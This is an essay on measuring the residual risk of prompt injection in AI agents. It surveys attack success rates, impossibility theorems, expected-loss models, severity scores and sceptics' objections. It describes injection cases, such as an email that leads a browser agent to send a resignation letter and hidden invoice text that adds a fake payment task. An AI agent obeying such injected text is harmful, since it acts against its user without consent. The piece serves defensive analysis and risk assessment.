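# Measuring residual risk from vulnerabilities that cannot be fully eliminated

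## Weaknesses that can be reduced but not closed

Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI system treats an attacker's text as an instruction. It matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools such as a browser, email or a code editor. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's tests of Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker sends the user an email that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email in the inbox and follows its instructions. The agent sends the resignation letter without the user's knowledge and never writes the out-of-office reply.

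The attack came out of red teaming, authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker, so no real employee lost a job. The attacker was a language model that OpenAI had trained to find weak points in the agent, and OpenAI then trained the agent to resist what it had found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported in October 2026 on similar but real emails that the security company Barracuda had examined. One invoice email contained hidden text instructing the AI assistant summarising the inbox to add a fake urgent task about changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the main campaign was.

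Both emails are cases of indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text sits in content that the system reads for a user, and the user is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that a model produces what its safeguards should block. A jailbreak is universal when one method works across many requests. In security engineering, a vulnerability class is a family of weaknesses that share an underlying cause.

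The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. Anthropic tested browser agents with an adaptive attacker, which studies the defence and changes its attack in response, and allowed it 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model alone, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 1.4% when the model had improved safeguards around it.

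That 1.4% success rate alone does not measure residual risk, which is the likelihood and size of the harm that could still occur with safeguards in place. Residual risk also depends on the system's exposure (how often it receives hostile input in use) and on what a hijacked agent can do. Attacks might succeed equally often against an agent that can only summarise text and one that can send money, but hijacking the second could do more harm.

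### Why SQL injection has a complete fix

Attackers were getting programs to treat data as commands long before language models existed. The best-known example is SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old and is named after SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A shop's website might add whatever a visitor typed to an unfinished command, such as "find the orders of the customer named ...", and send the whole string to the database. The database then parses the string, using keywords and punctuation to work out which parts are commands and which are values. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the value early, so the parser treats the rest of the typed text as part of the command. Attackers have copied and altered entire databases this way.

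Parameterised queries remove the step where this goes wrong. The program first sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database parses it, which fixes the command's structure. The program then sends the visitor's text, which the database puts into the slot as a value without parsing it. Even if the visitor types a valid command, the database only looks for a customer with that name. The protection therefore also holds for inputs nobody has tried, so a developer only has to check whether the program uses parameterised queries everywhere, without estimating how often they fail.

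A language model has no separate slot for untrusted data. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the email into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, using the same table whoever wrote it, and calculates from the whole sequence how probable each possible next token is. This calculation produces both replies to the user and commands to send emails. Developers mark where the trusted part ends and train models to give the marked instructions more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and they affect the output only through learned probabilities, so they can't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the email. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) found that such training reduces the risk of injection without eliminating it.

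In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), addressed security professionals who assume that prompt injection is like SQL injection and that someone will find an equivalent of the parameterised query. David C argued that current defences (detectors, training, ways of marking text as data) all try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not contain it. The post instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that an attacker without them can trick into acting on the attacker's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argued that its owners should reduce the likelihood and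 impact of attacks, for instance by limiting what the system can do, and should reconsider using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The post is more guarded than some of the headlines that followed. David C wrote that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated the way SQL injection can be. The argument from tokens explains well why nobody can guarantee by construction that attacks will fail. It does not establish how low the failure rate can go, and a model might in principle learn to tell instructions from data so well that attacks almost never work.

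Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", was unlikely ever to be fully solved, though the company expected to keep reducing the real-world risk. This comparison gives a different reason to think the problem is permanent. People can tell a letter from their bank apart from an order from their employer, but swindlers still fool some of them because they can study their victims and try again. If the comparison holds, even an agent that could tell who wrote each piece of text would sometimes fall for a well-made lie.

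Users also often want an agent to act on what it reads, whereas nobody wants a database to execute a customer's name. Someone may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on a web page, or to do what a colleague's email requests. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) that one could call prompt injection "a feature, not a bug". A rule that no outside text may ever influence an action would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from doing much of its work.

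### Three different claims

Writers often say that prompt injection cannot be fixed. In July 2026, the security author Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that "We know that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case" (Schneier, 2026). A reader replied that the paper in question did not prove this, that it concerned jailbreaks and not injected text, and that other kinds of model seemed possible. The reader had a point. "Cannot be fixed" may mean that nobody knows a fix, that no fix exists for models built like today's, or that no fix exists that leaves the system useful. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

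There is good evidence that nobody knows a fix for prompt injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, published in September 2026, concluded that the defences in the literature only partly reduce the risk, and that the studies are hard to compare because they use different agents, attacks and criteria of success. A month later *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, combined 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and ran them against 19 models. A substantial fraction of the 41,824 attack runs succeeded, and greater capability alone did not make a model more robust. Practitioners take the same view. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes widely used rankings of software risks, still ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language models. Ariel Fogel,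 a contributor to that project, called it an unsolved architectural problem in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). This is the state of research in 2026, and a good idea could change it.

### Is a fix impossible for this kind of model?

The earliest of the well-known theorems concerns training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treated a trained model as a mixture of two text generators, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

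$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, $P_-$ and $P_+$ are the probabilities under the ill-behaved and the well-behaved generator, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved one before anybody has typed a prompt. Training makes $\alpha$ small. A prompt then shifts the weights. If it consists of sentences that the ill-behaved generator would write far more readily than the well-behaved one, the mixture tilts towards the ill-behaved generator, and on average each such sentence multiplies the odds by a factor of about $e^\beta$ or more, where $\beta$ measures how different the two generators remain. Repeated multiplication overcomes any starting handicap. A prompt of

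$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to +1, within $\varepsilon$ of the ill-behaved generator's level.

The necessary prompt length depends on $\alpha$ only through its logarithm, so making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt by a fixed amount. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20 for Meta's LLaMA models. A value of 18 corresponds to a weight of about one in 66 million. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the formula gives prompts of roughly one to seven sentences. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, a few sentences made the model behave badly, although the experiment used a model fine-tuned to behave badly in place of the ill-behaved generator, because nobody can extract that generator from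 a real model.

The theorem requires that $\alpha$ be greater than zero, so it would not apply if training could remove a behaviour altogether. It also requires that the ill-behaved generator stay ill-behaved and distinguishable whatever the prompt, and that the attacker can write as much text as the formula requires. It does not cover filters or other safeguards outside the model. It assumes that the attacker writes the prompt, as in a jailbreak, whereas the sender of a hostile email controls only part of what the agent reads. Wolf and colleagues did extend the result to models given a fixed set of good instructions first, in which case the attacker's text must grow in proportion to the length of those instructions.

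Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, dealt with prompt injection directly. They begin with the problem of telling trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal numbers. Given equal amounts of each, the best possible guesser errs at the rate

$$P_e^\star = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. Any overlap means some errors. They add that outside text necessarily enters the calculation that decides on actions, since a model that ignored it could not answer questions about it, and that there are endlessly many ways to word or encode the same content while training covers finitely many. From this they conclude that nothing inside the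 shared calculation can guarantee that decisions about tools and refusals depend on what a text means and never on how someone has encoded it.

This argument soundly explains why no guarantee is available, but it is weaker as a proof that attacks must exist. Training leaves the response to a new wording unconstrained, but that response can still be right, and in the paper's own small experiment both models refused all five attacks. The argument also assumes that the two kinds of text overlap inside the model. Pant and colleagues support this assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, where the two kinds are statistically closer in the last layers than in the early middle ones, but two sets of points can be close without overlapping.

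The property proved unattainable also differs from safety against injection, because an agent that obeyed every order in every email, however encoded, would satisfy it. Even a slight difference in an agent's probability of refusing between two encodings would violate it.

Pant and colleagues list designs that the theorem does not cover, including models that process instructions and data in separate channels and systems in which ordinary software outside the model authorises each action. ASIDE, an existing proposal, gives instruction tokens and data tokens different numerical representations from the first layer on. An unforgeable label like this shows who wrote a piece of text, but whether the model ignores orders in text labelled as data still depends on its training.

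### Is a fix impossible if the system has to stay useful?

An agent that reads nothing from outside is immune to indirect injection, so any interesting impossibility result must require the system to be useful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) applies this requirement to filters, which are programs that inspect a prompt and decide whether to pass it to the model. The filter must accept ordinary innocent prompts. It must also run much faster than the model, since otherwise one might as well use the filter instead.

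Their proof uses the time-lock puzzle from cryptography, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many machines working at once. An attacker encrypts a harmful request, with the puzzle's solution as the key, and hides it in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request, but the filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

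The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. More important for practice, it shows only that some models cannot be protected by any fast filter, and the proof uses a model built to decode hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that this model's behaviour may be contrived, but defend the result as a warning because stylised weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real thefts. They prove a similar result for filters on a model's output, where harm is hard to recognise. Some harmful acts by an agent are easy to recognise, such as a payment to an unknown account. The resignation letter is harder to judge because whether it is harmful depends on what the user wanted. Neither result rules out building safety into the model itself, and Ball and colleagues take both results as a reason to pursue that approach.

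*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof about wrappers, programs that rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. No wrapper can at the same time give similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity), leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe. The proof treats prompts as points in a connected space, with a danger score that changes smoothly and counts as safe below some threshold. Because the wrapper is continuous and leaves every safe point in place, it must also leave in place the points at the edge of the safe region. Those points score exactly at the threshold, so they are not safe.

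Taken alone, this is a minor failure on a borderline prompt. If danger also rises steeply enough beyond the borderline, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. But the result depends mainly on the assumption that the defence is continuous, and real defences need not be. For example, a program that replaces every unsafe prompt with the same refusal is discontinuous, yet it leaves safe prompts unchanged and lets none of the unsafe ones through. The difficulty is recognising the unsafe prompts, which the theorem does not address. Bhatt and colleagues state that it also does not cover training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters or human review.

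The claim that making an agent safer must make it less useful rests mainly on experience. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight defences, from text filters to monitors that watch an agent's actions, and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Text filters were quick but failed against more sophisticated attacks. Any strict defence also loses some usefulness to false positives, which are harmless requests or actions that a safeguard blocks. However, these eight are a small sample of the defences people might invent, so the result does not show that no defence could combine all three qualities.

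### The challenge of July 2026

Some observers now doubt the premise altogether. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July 2026 that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios, provided that two extra layers of protection were switched on. In a separate test without such a clean result, Schneier noted, an attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of getting through at least once, against 5.5% for the previous model. (This quantity is the success within k attempts, here with k equal to 15.)

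The theorems rule out guarantees, or certain defences under certain assumptions, so they are all compatible with a model on which testers find no working attack. Parameterised queries provide a stronger assurance than that test result because the structure of the system determines what happens to the next input, whereas someone has to send a language model the next email to find out how it responds.

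Developers can stop counting attacks on a weakness once the system's design makes it impossible to exploit. Developers of AI agents have no such design for the model itself, so they can expect a patient enough attacker to succeed sometimes. What is the use of measuring the true success rate if it will never be zero?

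## The case for measuring the remaining risk

Companies are already deploying AI agents, and each has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company deciding whether to connect an agent to its staff's email relies on some estimate of how often attacks would succeed and how much harm they would do, even if nobody has written the estimate down. Agents differ in how well they resist attacks, so a test that shows which agent is more resistant can improve the decision, even if attacks sometimes succeed against both.

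Security agencies and developers broadly take this view. In the NCSC post, David C wrote that organisations have to manage the risk in how they design, build and operate a system. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked in January 2026 for information on securing AI agents. VentureBeat reported that corporate buyers were starting to ask vendors for figures. It also listed the UK government's AI Security Institute among the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.

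Developers obtain such figures by attacking their own systems. In January 2025, Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* described a test built on a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, controls, wants and can spend. In this test, the attacker controls one email and wants private information that the user has mentioned to the agent, such as a passport number, but does not know what else the conversation contains. Programs write the email and revise it based on the agent's responses until it works. Google then measures, across many different conversations, how often such emails get the agent to send out the information. Google made the attacks as strong as possible because the failure of a weak attack reveals little.

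Attack success rates can differ greatly between uses of the same model. Anthropic published separate rates for different uses of Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extra reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A buyer can use these figures to choose the coding agent and postpone the one that operates a computer. For Gemini 3, Google published only improvements over earlier models, which are harder to use because a halved success rate might have fallen from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

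### When a test is worth its cost

In decision theory, the value of information is the benefit of learning something before making a choice. A test has this value only if at least one of its possible results would change the choice. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that information that cannot change a decision has no such value, even if it makes predictions more accurate. A test can therefore be valuable without ever finding that the rate of successful attacks is zero. Someone who would buy an extra safeguard if more than 5% of attacks succeeded only needs to know whether the rate is above 5%.

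To work out what a test is worth, one needs an estimate of the loss at stake:

$$\text{expected loss per year} = N \times h \times p \times q \times c$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks the agent performs in a year, $h$ is the share of tasks in which it meets hostile content, and $p$ is the probability that the attack then succeeds. $q$ is the probability that a successful attack does harm, and $c$ is the average loss when it does.

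Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent performs a million tasks a day and meets hostile content in one task out of 100,000. That makes 10 attacks a day, or 3,650 a year. If 0.5% of them succeed, the company suffers about 18 successful attacks a year, and if 8.5% succeed, about 310. (The two rates are the lowest and highest among the models in a public attack competition. The other figures are invented.)

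Suppose also that half of the successes do harm, at an average cost of £2,000, so that a success costs £1,000 on average. The expected loss is then about £18,000 a year if the rate is 0.5% and £310,000 if it is 8.5%. A filter that stops every attack would cost the company £200,000 a year, so it would pay for itself only at the higher rate. If the company considers the two rates equally likely, it expects to lose about £164,000 a year without the filter, so it would not buy it. If a test showed that the true rate was 8.5%, the company would buy the filter and save £110,000. Because there is a 50% chance of that result, the company should be willing to pay up to about £55,000 for the test. If the filter cost £1 million a year, the company would not buy it at either rate, so the test would have no value for this decision.

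### Who controls each term

| Term | Who mainly controls it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Deployer | Decides how widely to use the agent |
| Share with hostile content | Attacker, partly deployer | The attacker picks targets; the deployer picks what the agent reads |
| Probability of success | Developer and attacker | The developer trains the model and adds safeguards; the attacker invests effort |
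| Probability of harm after a success | Deployer | Requires approval for risky actions or withholds tools |
| Size of loss | Deployer | Limits payments and access to data |

For the last two terms, David C recommended assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents*, which applies an established method for estimating cyber losses, assesses an agent by whether it reads untrusted content, can reach sensitive data or systems, and can change things or send messages outside. Allowing an agent only two of these removes entire routes to a loss from the sum. For an agent with all three and no human check, the institute puts the vulnerability to a targeted attack close to 1.0. This assumption is cautious, and a company that used it for an agent with a true vulnerability of 0.5% would overestimate its losses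 two-hundredfold.

The hostile share is likely to rise when attacks pay. *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) reports that Google found 32% more malicious injections on the public web in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google expected further growth because more capable agents are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. OODA Loop's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* described the attacks as still fairly unsophisticated, but Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for them by August. Coker reported a limited number of incidents that month, but this may reflect how few attackers have tried rather than how well agents resist them.

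If attackers in the worked example noticed that the weaker agent was profitable and tripled their attempts against it, successful attacks would rise from 310 to about 930 with no change in the agent. An estimate that assumed a fixed hostile share would understate the advantage of the more resistant agent.

### Two attempts to put the numbers to use

Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, carried the calculation through to money. They built a question-answering system from a small DeepSeek model and a store of invented names and social security numbers, then attacked it automatically in five ways. From $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, they estimated the probability of success as

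$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This rule, which comes from Laplace, never gives a probability of zero. After 50 failed attempts to extract personal data, for example, it gives 1/52, or about 2%. Moulton and colleagues then simulated each kind of attack 10,000 times and drew a loss from an assumed range whenever the attack succeeded. For leaked personal data, the range was $5,000 to $500,000.

Without safeguards, the expected losses from the five attacks totaled $313,712. Blocking access to the personal records reduced the total to $18,966, while redacting names and numbers reduced it to $134,425. A filter on the system's answers, as configured for the test, reduced it only to $312,256. Moulton and colleagues assumed that each control cost $30,000 a year, so the first two appeared to be good investments and the filter did not.

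The totals are less informative. The calculation has no term for how often attacks occur, so comparing the loss from one attack of each kind with a yearly cost assumes that each happens once a year. If each happened once in ten years, even the best control would save slightly less than it cost. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the work that users cannot do once the records are out of reach. But changing the frequency of all five attacks together would not alter the ranking of the controls by the losses they prevent, and a company that can afford only one control needs that ranking to choose.

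*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposed tracking risk while an agent works. It builds on an idea from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government: give each task a limited amount of risk, add up the risk of every action, and intervene when the total exceeds the limit. This can catch attacks that rules about single actions miss. For instance, an injected log entry might cause an agent to restart a service so often that it stays offline, even though each restart is permitted.

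RATION counts an agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the tokens it uses. When a count exceeds the 95th percentile of harmless past runs, RATION prompts the agent to reconsider. It blocks any action that breaks a limit in the user's request, such as an email to someone the user did not name. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from 38.7% to 16.5% with no loss of useful work. However, the counts measure risk only roughly, because an email that gives away a password counts as a single call.

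### Severity scores

Many organisations already rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Researchers have tried to extend CVSS to AI systems so that security teams can compare prompt injection with their other problems. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored threats to language models with CVSS and a second rating method, and noted that both methods leave room for subjective judgement.

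A single score also fits poorly when an attack takes several steps. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, therefore combined CVSS with attack trees, diagrams that have the attacker's goal at the root and the steps towards it on the branches. An earlier companion study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), had multiplied a score for likelihood by a score for impact. In the newer framework, each step receives the CVSS exploitability score

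$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

whose factors stand for how close the attacker must get (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a legitimate user has to do something (UI). Nagaraja and Bahsi mostly borrowed the values from known software flaws that resemble the step. Where an attacker can choose between steps, the branch takes the score of the easiest, and where the attacker needs all of them, it takes the score of the hardest. The analyst adds the impact once, at the root.

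The worked example is an AI assistant for a hospital, with an attacker who wants to interfere with treatment. The attacker can gain control of what reaches the model in five ways, such as stealing a login. The easiest of these scores 3.89, as does the injection itself. Adding 3.60 for impact and rounding up gives a severity of 7.5. Securing all five routes lowers the severity to 5.3. Using only defences around the model lowers it to 5.9. Adding human approval to the secured routes leaves it at 5.3, because the hardest step already determines the score.

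The framework helps show where a defence would break the attack, but it distinguishes poorly between risks, since 13 of the 15 branches score 7.5. It also doesn't use measured success rates. If an analyst decides that a defence makes injection "high complexity", the score for that step falls from 3.89 to 2.22, whether the defence reduces successful attacks from 8.5% to 8% or to 0.5%. Securing the five routes may also achieve less than the drop to 5.3 suggests, because someone who plants text in a document that the assistant reads doesn't need to steal a login. Nagaraja and Bahsi themselves call the scores "primarily a ranking and comparison tool".

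OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is developing a version of CVSS for agents. It raises a flaw's CVSS score part of the way to 10, depending on ten features of the agent such as autonomy, tools and memory. It then multiplies that score by a factor between 1 (weak safeguards) and 0.67 (strong ones). A flaw with a base score of 6.0, in an agent with half the possible feature points and a published demonstration of the attack, scores 7.9 with weak safeguards and 5.3 with strong ones.

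OWASP set the minimum factor at 0.67 because it judged that no safeguard removes all the residual risk. As a result, a safeguard that stops nine attacks in ten can receive the same factor as one that stops 999 in 1,000. OWASP calls the minimum provisional until organisations report data from real use. It also warns users not to average the scores, because a step from 5 to 6 may not add as much harm as a step from 9 to 10, or may add more.

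### The trouble with multiplying guesses

Unlike these scores, the risk equation includes the measured rate, but its other terms are often guesses. If the hostile share, the probability of harm and the size of loss could each be ten times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. This uncertainty matters less when comparing agents. Two agents that do the same work for the same company share those three terms, so if attacks succeed 8.5% of the time against one and 0.5% against the other, the first has 17 times the expected loss, whatever the values of the shared terms.

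That ratio holds only if the terms are independent, which they may not be when attackers choose their targets. Terrorism analysts have argued over the same problem. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms, relies on subjective numbers and handles adaptive attackers poorly. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) still considered it suitable in principle to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The two positions are compatible, since a function can allow for terms that affect one another.

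Brown and Cox gave an example in which simple multiplication leads to a bad decision. A terrorist can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The usual analysis predicts B, so all the protection goes there. But if the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where B would fail. Brown and Cox calculated that splitting the protection would then save 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending against B alone.

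Attackers can likewise test a commercial agent before using an injection against its customers, and they can read published success rates. Brown and Cox recommend considering every attack probability that the defender cannot rule out and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the filter example, a company that could not rule out a twentyfold rise in hostile content would buy the filter even at a success rate of 0.5%.

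Developers who measure the remaining risk do not present their rates as guarantees. OpenAI described its testing as a way to find attacks before criminals do and make them more expensive, and it still advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. Google uses its tests alongside monitoring and ordinary security engineering. In a post about its Workspace office software, it wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you solve and move on from.

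The average number of successful attacks can also be the wrong basis for deciding whether to use an agent. Eighteen a year may be tolerable if each misdirects a small payment, but not if any one of them could change a patient's treatment. Then a lower success rate would justify using the agent only if the hospital could tolerate the attacks that still succeeded.

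## The case that failure rates say little about security

The expected-loss calculation assumes that a certain share of attacks succeed. Sceptics object that attackers choose their attacks and can keep changing them until one works. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, often hears the argument that a defence which works 99% of the time is worth having because no security fix is perfect. Willison replies that parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely, and that a developer who applies them wrongly can fix the mistake and restore full protection. If these queries were only 99% effective, Willison argues, nothing people do online with databases would be safe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison applied the same standard to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks and called that rate "very much a failing grade".

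### Attackers who keep trying

Willison assumes that an attacker can easily try again after a failure and that a single success does serious harm. If both are true, any defence that doesn't stop every attack will eventually fail, and the share it stops hardly matters.

The risk left by a defence that stops 99% of attacks depends on why the other 1% succeed. If every attempt has a separate 1% chance of success, the attacker needs about 100 tries on average. But the defence may always stop 99 of the 100 attacks in a test and never stop the last one. An attacker who finds that one can then use it every time, against every customer. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases is closer to this second case, so its 99% describes the test collection better than it describes a determined attacker's chances.

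Repeated attempts do not always succeed, however. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak secrets. Willison reported with some surprise, in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, that none of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The volume of email also led Google to suspend an account, which suggests that persistence can attract attention. But this was one assistant, with explicit instructions never to reveal credentials because of an email. When the same model operated a computer in Anthropic's tests, persistent attackers often succeeded despite the safeguards.

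The comparison with SQL injection gives developers a good reason to choose a complete fix where one exists. Someone buying an email agent has no complete fix available and must choose among imperfect agents or do without. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that even SQL injection caused large breaches in the 2010s, including at Sony Pictures and LinkedIn, because many organisations had not protected their websites. Willison could fairly answer that those organisations had a complete fix available.

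Willison's objection is therefore strongest where a single successful attack would be intolerable. It is weaker where each success does little harm and attackers do not adapt, because raising the share of stopped attacks from 95% to 99% then prevents four fifths of the remaining losses.

### Why software has no load limit

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, raised a more general objection in 2006. Engineers can calculate a bridge's load limit without loading a copy until it collapses, and testers rate safes by how long they resist attack. Bellovin wanted similar measures for software but concluded that they were out of reach for the foreseeable future. Any program can contain bugs, including security software, and a single bug can defeat a whole layer of defence. Extra layers help less than one might hope because an attacker can break them one at a time, so the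 effort required adds up rather than multiplies.

Suppose each of three layers takes 100 tries to break. An attacker who can work on them one at a time needs about 300 tries, while one who must break all three at once, without learning which layers held, needs about a million. Bellovin thought attackers usually have the easier case, since they can buy a copy of a system and probe each layer in private.

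AI agents may fall somewhere in between. The same injected text has to pass a filter, mislead the model and cause an action that no later check blocks. Rewording it to pass the filter may make it less effective against the model. But an attacker with their own account may be able to see which layer stopped each attempt, and layers built from similar models may share weaknesses. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers could therefore greatly overstate the system's strength, so developers need to attack the whole system.

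Language models are also less brittle than ordinary code in one respect, because the same injected text may work on one run and fail on the next, whereas a software flaw can often be exploited every time once someone has found it. A failure rate therefore measures how often a particular text works, but someone may later write a more effective one.

In *Measuring Security*, Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans later wrote that the fundamental challenge is that any security metric requires assumptions and abstractions. This conclusion is less discouraging than Bellovin's earlier one, because testers can state their assumptions and others can challenge them.

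### What a test can refute

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Cormac Herley (2016) argues that no number of failed attacks can show that a system is secure, meaning that it will avoid bad outcomes in the future. A single successful attack shows that the system is not secure, but even if every attack so far has failed, a later one may succeed.

Herley also concluded that if no observation can show that a system is secure, then none can refute the claim that it is insecure. Someone who predicts that an agent will be hijacked, without saying when, can maintain the prediction after any number of years without a hijacking. The claim that a particular safeguard is necessary cannot be refuted either, because that would require finding a system that is secure without it. People can therefore add safeguards to the list of necessary ones in response to new fears, but can never use evidence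 to remove one. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the advice to choose a longer one.

Willison's verdict on 99% is open to the same criticism unless it comes with conditions, such as how many tries the attacker gets and over what period. Herley's remedy is to claim better outcomes under stated conditions:

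$$\text{Outcome}(X \mid \text{conditions}) > \text{Outcome}(\text{not } X \mid \text{conditions})$$

Here $X$ is a safeguard, and the outcome might be how much money its users lose to fraud. If researchers find no difference under conditions where the safeguard should make one, they have refuted the claim. For an attack that hits one user in a million each year, Herley estimated that such a comparison would probably take millions of users and several years.

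Attack success rates are much quicker to obtain than data on actual losses, but they don't measure those losses. If a secure password is defined as one that withstands many guesses, running a cracking program can prove that a longer password is more secure. It does not show that people with longer passwords lose fewer accounts. Similarly, a test can show that an agent resists more of the tester's attacks without showing that its users suffer fewer thefts.

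Mathematical proofs of security have a similar weakness, because they rest on assumptions about what attackers can do. Böhme (2024) observed in *Guarantees in Security* that attackers still find flaws despite provable security. A sceptic who rejected every measure that falls short of certainty would have to reject many proofs too.

Vilhelm Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed attempts to measure security published between 1981 and 2008 and asked how researchers had validated them. For most methods, it was unclear whether the results held for systems in use. Many assumptions came from other fields, without good evidence that they applied to security. Verendel concluded that relying on such methods was risky. Miani, Zarpelão and Mendes (2015) were still studying this lack of validation in *An Investigation About the Absence of Validation on Security Quantification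 Methods*.

A lack of validation does not show that the methods fail. In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (2010), on the blog Shostack + Friends, the security author Adam Shostack objected to Verendel's question of whether numbers could represent security "correctly". He argued that numbers cannot correctly represent health either, but we can still usefully measure many aspects of it. The comparison also supports Verendel. Doctors trust blood pressure readings because researchers followed patients and found that high readings predicted strokes. Attack success rates need similar evidence linking them to losses in real-world use.

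### Attacks that are hard to define

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have made it harder even to count successful attacks. They compare today's tests with earlier research on image classifiers, where the rules might let an attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 to make a program mislabel a picture. Anyone could check the label, and a program could calculate which small changes would do the most damage. Even so, the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and many tests of defences lacked rigour.

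An attacker can send a language model any text, and programs search for effective texts much less efficiently than for effective pixel changes in images. People may disagree about whether a reply is harmful, so testers often use another language model as the judge. A defence that filters replies with a similar model can score almost perfectly because the filter and the judge miss the same attacks. Developers update their models without announcing it, so a team repeating a test may be testing a different system. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

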